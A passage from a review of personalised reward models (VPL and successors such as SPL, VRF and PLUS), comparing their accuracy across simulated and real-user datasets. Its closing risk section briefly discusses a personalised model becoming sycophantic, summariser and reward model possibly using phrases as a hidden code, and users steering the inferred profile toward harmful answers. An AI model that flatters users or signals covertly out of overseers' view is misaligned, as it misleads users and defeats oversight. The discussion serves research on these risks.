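SPL makes three changes to VPL. The first builds the reversed-choice test into training, by adding a penalty:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of σ², the subscript marks the encoder's output for the reversed choices, and η is 0.1. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The penalty is 1 for an encoder that ignores the choices, because it gives the same μ both times, and 0 for one that reverses μ and leaves ℓ unchanged.

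The second change allows the distribution over z to take shapes other than a normal distribution. SPL draws a first z as VPL does, then passes it through two steps that each rescale and shift it. This is an inverse autoregressive flow, an existing technique in which the shift and scale for each number depend on the numbers before it. They also depend on an extra vector c from the encoder, which SPL splits into two parts:

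c_d = ½ (c − c_swap) and c_s = ½ (c + c_swap)

If one number in c is 5 for the user and 1 for the opposite user, then c_d is 2 and c_s is 3. For the opposite user, they are −2 and 3. The part that changes sign, c_d, reflects the direction of the choices, and SPL uses it only for the shift. The part that stays the same, c_s, reflects the background, such as what the questions were about, and SPL uses it only for the scale.

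The third change is to the reward model's input. SPL uses z to scale and shift each number in the response's embedding, instead of joining z to the embedding. The scaling affects each response differently, so its effect does not simply cancel when the model compares two rewards.

Kim and Kim tested the parts separately on UF-P-4 with the 8B model. Without the flow, accuracy stayed at about 57% whichever of the other parts they included. With the flow alone, it was 59.1%. Adding either the penalty or the new way of applying z to the flow raised accuracy to about 62.1%, and all three together gave 62.2%. The penalty alone may do little because a cosine ignores length, so an encoder can satisfy it with two tiny vectors that point in opposite directions. Even so, *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, has adopted the penalty to guard against collapse.

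Label noise also had little effect on SPL. When Kim and Kim flipped 25% of the preference labels in UF-P-4, the 3B model's accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 61.4%. Small context sets reduced accuracy more. With two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight, the model scored 58.1%, about 1 point above BTL, so a new user would have to answer quite a few questions to get much benefit.

### Why the two studies disagree

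The original paper reports a 25-point advantage for VPL on UF-P-2, and the retest reports none. β, the weight on the KL divergence from the prior, was 0 in the original and slightly above 0 in the retest, but this difference is probably not the main cause. Identifying one of four equally common types adds at least 1.39 (ln 4) to the KL divergence, which at β = 3 × 10⁻⁶ adds about 0.000004 to the loss. Better predictions would easily reduce the loss by more than that. Also, on UF-P-2, the retest's smallest β gave 0% active units with both models, while a β ten times larger left about 90% active. If the pull towards the prior were the main cause, we would expect the reverse.

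The data are a more likely explanation. BTL scored about 50% on UF-P-2 in the original and 62% in the retest. A model with no information about the user can't score 62% on a balanced dataset where the two types of user disagree on every pair, so the retest's version probably includes many pairs on which they agree.

The dataset sizes also suggest that Kim and Kim did not filter for disagreement. They list 61,678 training and evaluation samples for UF-P-2 and exactly twice as many for UF-P-4. If the types are equally represented, both sets have 30,839 samples per type, compared with roughly 4,000 and 7,500 pairs per type in the original. These counts should differ after filtering, because removing pairs on which two types agree should leave a different number from removing pairs on which all four agree. *CoPL* (2025), which also uses UF-P-4, describes this filtering as part of how both sets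 were made.

Filtering would affect VPL a great deal. On the original UF-P-2, a reward model that ignores the user can't lower its loss, so it has to use z. If the two types of user often agree, the model can improve quickly by learning what everyone likes, which is the second cause Kim and Kim suggest. Any agreed pairs in the context sets would also give the encoder no information about the user's type.

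Real preferences look more like the second case. In both datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, annotators preferred opposite responses in only a minority of pairs. The retest is therefore the better guide to how VPL would behave on ordinary preference data, although its users are simulated too.

The two studies also used different language models, and nobody has separated the effect of the model from the effect of the data. Poddar and colleagues have released their datasets and trained models, so this would be fairly simple to test. Training VPL on the original UF-P-2 with Llama 3, once with β at 0 and once at 3 × 10⁻⁶, would show whether the 25-point advantage remains.

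## VPL among other methods for serving people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment is work on making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) divide it into three kinds. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, a system with Overton pluralism gives the range of reasonable views in one answer. A system with steerable pluralism answers from whichever viewpoint the user or designer selects. A system with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in a population hold that view, so if 30% of them think eating meat is wrong, it answers that way 30% of the time.

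VPL offers steerable pluralism because changing z changes which responses the reward model scores highest. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* classifies personalised reward models in general as steerable pluralism.

### Fitting each user or combining users

The main alternative to personalisation is to combine everyone's preferences into one policy. Social choice theory studies rules for combining preferences, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice for AI Alignment* that the theory could guide developers. RLHF already applies one such rule, the Borda count, although developers did not choose it for its fairness.

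*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains a single policy to make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible.

In the earlier population, 60% of users want a detailed response and 40% want a concise one. Suppose users get 1 point for the response they want, 0 for the other, and 0.55 for one of medium length. Always giving the detailed response gives the highest average score, 0.6, but 40% of users get nothing. The MaxMin rule picks the medium response, since no mixture of the other two gives the worse-off group more than 0.5. A personalised chatbot that identified every user correctly would give everyone 1 point.

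Personalisation is clearly better for setting the length of an answer, if it works. But it requires that different people can have different outcomes. If two people share a kitchen, VPL can infer where each would put the bowl, but the bowl can only go in one place. Personalisation also can't settle what a chatbot should refuse to explain about weapons, or what it should do when one user's request would harm somebody else. Poddar and colleagues say they do not aim to reconcile differing preferences, so such decisions need a separate rule.

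MaxMin, which combines preferences across groups, has to compare the groups' rewards to find the worst-off one, but the BTL rule leaves the zero point of each group's rewards arbitrary.

### Ways to represent a user

The most direct way to personalise is to train a separate reward model for each user. Personalized RM, a 2024 method by Li, Lipton and Leqi, instead trains one model for everybody and learns a vector for each known user. Its loss combines predictions made with the user's own vector and predictions made with a generic one, so the model also learns common tastes. Both methods need further training for each new user, whereas VPL needs only a few answers from that user. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) also avoids retraining, by feeding embeddings of a user's past choices to a small network that predicts the next choice.

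Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods, including these, on three datasets. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models to simulate the users. TL;DR has comparisons of Reddit post summaries by five real annotators. The table gives accuracy with the most training data.

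| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Personalized RM | 86% | 88% | 68% |

VPL beat the shared reward only on P-SOUPS, where at least 30% of users disagree with the majority on 98% of pairs, compared with 16% of pairs on PersonalLLM. This fits the likely explanation for the conflicting UF-P results, that VPL makes little use of z when users mostly agree.

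This was a hard test for VPL because no dataset had more than eight users, which is very few for training its encoder. Personalized RM only has to learn the preferences of each of those users.

But a shortage of users can't be the whole explanation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) trained VPL on 1,000 simulated PersonalLLM users. Even in the setting with the most varied tastes, VPL scored 86.6%, compared with 90.4% for a shared reward and 95.3% for their own method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF).

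VRF keeps VPL's idea of inferring a probability distribution for each user, but it also learns a small set of reward functions that everyone shares, usually eight. A user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(A, user) = w₁r₁(A) + w₂r₂(A) + … + w₈r₈(A)

To find the weights, an encoder turns each of the user's past comparisons into a normal distribution. VRF multiplies these distributions together, which gives the more certain ones more influence. For example, combining a distribution of mean 2 and variance 1 with one of mean 0 and variance 4 gives a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.8. Each shared reward function also has a distribution in the same space, and the functions whose distributions are closest to the user's get the most weight. A user who has answered only one or two questions can therefore benefit from patterns that VRF learned from other people.

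### Minorities and new users

One of the eight PersonalLLM users agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time. In Dong and colleagues' test, the shared reward and VPL each predicted this user's choices 35% of the time. Personalized RM scored 57%, a separate model 71% and GPO 81%, though GPO fell below 50% for two other users. Dong and colleagues conclude that VPL does not protect minority users.

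Their figures for VPL and the shared reward are identical to two decimal places for all eight users. A VPL model that didn't use z would behave much like a shared reward model, but two separately trained networks would rarely match so exactly. The match could be a copying error, in which case we don't know how well VPL served the minority user.

Dong and colleagues also say that VPL can adapt to new users. Its design allows this, but they did not include VPL in their new-user test. In that test, GPO scored 83% with 30 comparisons per user, compared with 74% for the shared reward and 85% for separate models trained on the full data. A user's past choices can therefore be enough for good predictions without retraining, at least when users are simulated and perfectly consistent.

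### A written summary in place of the vector

Wan and Jaques, two members of the VPL team, later worked on Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), a method that describes the user in words (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training repeats four steps.

1. A language model, the summariser, reads a few of the user's past choices and writes a short summary of their preferences.
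2. The reward model reads this summary along with a new prompt and two responses, and predicts which response the user chose.
3. The log-probability of the user's actual choice becomes the summariser's reward, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely.
4. The reward model trains on the summaries to improve its own predictions.

Unlike VPL, PLUS needs reinforcement learning to train its summariser, because gradients cannot pass back through sampled words. If a summary mentions that the user likes cats, and the reward model then gives the user's actual choice a 90% probability, the summariser's reward is ln(0.9), or −0.11. The reward for a vague summary that leaves the probability at 50% is −0.69.

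Before training, the summariser described one user in the Pets dataset as preferring short, factual statements, which did not help predict whether the user would choose cats or dogs. After training, its summaries named the preferred animal.

The table shows results for a small reward model (0.5 billion parameters), averaged over three seeds. The reward model in the last column received a written description of the user's true preferences.

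| Test set | Shared reward | VPL | Untrained summariser | PLUS | True preferences given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 44.2% | 100% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Pets, new animals | 49.5% | 44.8% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | 58.1% | 58.4% | 59.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| UF-P-4 | 53.5% | 54.2% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 70.6% |

On UF-P-2, PLUS did as well as the model with the true preferences, while VPL barely improved on the shared reward. VPL still scored only 57% and 59% on UF-P-2 with two larger reward models, each with 3 billion parameters. The shared reward scored 58%, which again suggests that the data included pairs on which both types of user agree. On UF-P-4, PLUS closed about half of the gap between the shared reward and the model with the true preferences.

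PLUS also seems to need fewer comparisons from each user than SPL, Kim and Kim's modified version of VPL. With two to four comparisons per user and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, PLUS scored 62.8% on UF-P-4, against 58.1% for SPL. The two teams may have prepared the data differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

The new-animals test took models trained only on cat and dog choices and tested them on users choosing between birds and rabbits. VPL did no better than guessing, because its encoder had learned to separate cat lovers from dog lovers and had no training on preferences for birds. A summariser can write "birds", which a language model can already interpret. The untrained summariser scored 86%, so most of the advantage on this test came from describing preferences in words.

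Training mattered much more on the UltraFeedback sets. Even when GPT-4o, a far larger model, wrote the summaries, a trained reward model scored only 59.3% on UF-P-2 and 60.8% on UF-P-4.

### Tests on real people

Several groups have tested VPL on the PRISM ratings. Each person held at most six conversations, on topics that varied from person to person, so PRISM has little data about each person. The table compares VPL with PLUS and VRF in the tests their developers ran.

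| Test | Shared reward | VPL | Developers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUS study, known users | 59.8% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| PLUS study, new users | 62.9% | 59.1% | 59.7% |
| VRF study, known users | 60.0% | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| VRF study, new users | 60.2% | 58.8% | 61.6% |

Any gains are small. The PLUS study used about 1,000 test examples for known users, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 3 points. For new users, both VPL and PLUS did worse than ignoring the user. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being too small for how much its users differ. Inconsistent answers may also limit what any method can achieve on PRISM. A reward model that received known users' own ratings of what they value in a chatbot scored only 62.6%.

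VRF did beat the shared reward for new users by 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues attribute VRF's advantage partly to the shared reward functions, which suggests that VPL may struggle on sparse data because of how it infers the vector rather than because it uses one.

*SynthesizeMe!* used data selected to leave more room for personalisation. It kept users with at least five comparisons, used a language model to select questions on which reasonable people might disagree, and removed pairs whose outcome was too obvious. On PRISM, VPL scored 58% with both the 3B and 8B Llama models. GPO scored 55% and 56%, and PAL, which represents each user as a mixture of a few typical users, scored 57% and 54%.

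The same experiments used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. VPL had only 23 users to train on there and scored 57% and 55%, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

A shared reward model did better on both datasets, scoring 62% and 64% on PRISM and 69% and 68% on Chatbot Arena. It trained on the much larger unfiltered data, so this doesn't show that personalisation made the results worse. The comparison still matters to a developer choosing between the methods, because a shared model can learn from the many people who have given too few answers for personalisation.

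### Whether users can read and correct the result

A user who looked at their own z would see several hundred numbers they couldn't interpret. With PLUS, they could read the summary and see if it was wrong. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit the summary, though they did not test this.

PLUS's summaries may be readable without being accurate. They are rewarded for helping the reward model predict choices, so the summarizer and the reward model could end up using phrases as a code between them. Nam and colleagues found some evidence against this by testing the summaries on GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. Its accuracy in predicting new PRISM users' choices rose from 65.9% to 72.1% when it received the summaries. The stronger GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without them.

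They also had GPT-4o write responses with and without the summaries, and the personalised responses won 72% of the time. But the judge was a reward model trained on users' stated values, and it predicted new users' actual choices only 62% of the time, so the win rate is weak evidence that users would have preferred the personalised responses.

SynthesizeMe also describes users in words. A language model guesses the reasons for a user's choices, and the method keeps the guesses that help predict the same user's other choices. The model then turns these into a persona. PRISM users had separately written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. When the largest model wrote the personas, GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of them a strong match for their own user's statement and 46–47% a strong match for a random user's, so most of what made the personas look accurate would also apply to many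 other people.

### Risks and limits of personalisation

Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic and tell users what they want to hear. VPL learns from users' choices, which can reflect mistaken beliefs as well as preferences. If someone keeps picking the answer that supports their mistaken belief about a medicine, a reward model that predicts their choices well will also reward similar answers.

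The UF-P-2 dataset contains a form of this problem. In its original version, the two types of user disagree on every pair, so a perfectly personalised reward model would always score the less honest response higher for users who value helpfulness. It would get full marks on the test, but it is hard to see why a chatbot should be less honest with some people.

Users could also deliberately answer the context questions so that the inferred z favours harmful responses. Poddar and colleagues suggest that VPL's probability distribution could help identify rare behaviour. But the minorities that VPL is supposed to serve also have rare preferences, so rarity alone doesn't distinguish them from people with bad intentions. A low probability under the prior would also mean very little in the UF-P experiments, where the KL weight was 0.

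Their more practical proposal is to let designers list topics on which the model does not personalise. They take the idea from Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. They did not test their proposal, and someone would still have to decide which topics go on the list and what the common answer to each should be.

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) propose a way to divide up these decisions. Governments would set limits that nobody can override, companies would add their own restrictions, and users could personalise the model within both sets of limits. The researchers also worry about privacy, over-reliance on chatbots and political polarisation, which could get worse even if every user were happy with their own chatbot.

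Personalisation could also damage abilities that everybody wants. Dong and colleagues tested separate models for each user, starting with a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, a standard test, and training it further on each dataset. They report that scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%, with the largest falls after training on P-SOUPS.

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
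|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Separate model per user | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Shared reward | 70% | 58% | 65% |

The separate models lost 20 points on ordinary chat, 10 on safety and 7 on reasoning. The shared model lost more on all three, so personalisation can't be the main cause of the damage. Training on the P-SOUPS data seems harmful in itself, and more harmful when one model has to fit contradictory labels. On TL;DR, the separate models lost almost nothing. Dong and colleagues did not run this experiment on VPL, so VPL's effect on safety and reasoning is unknown.
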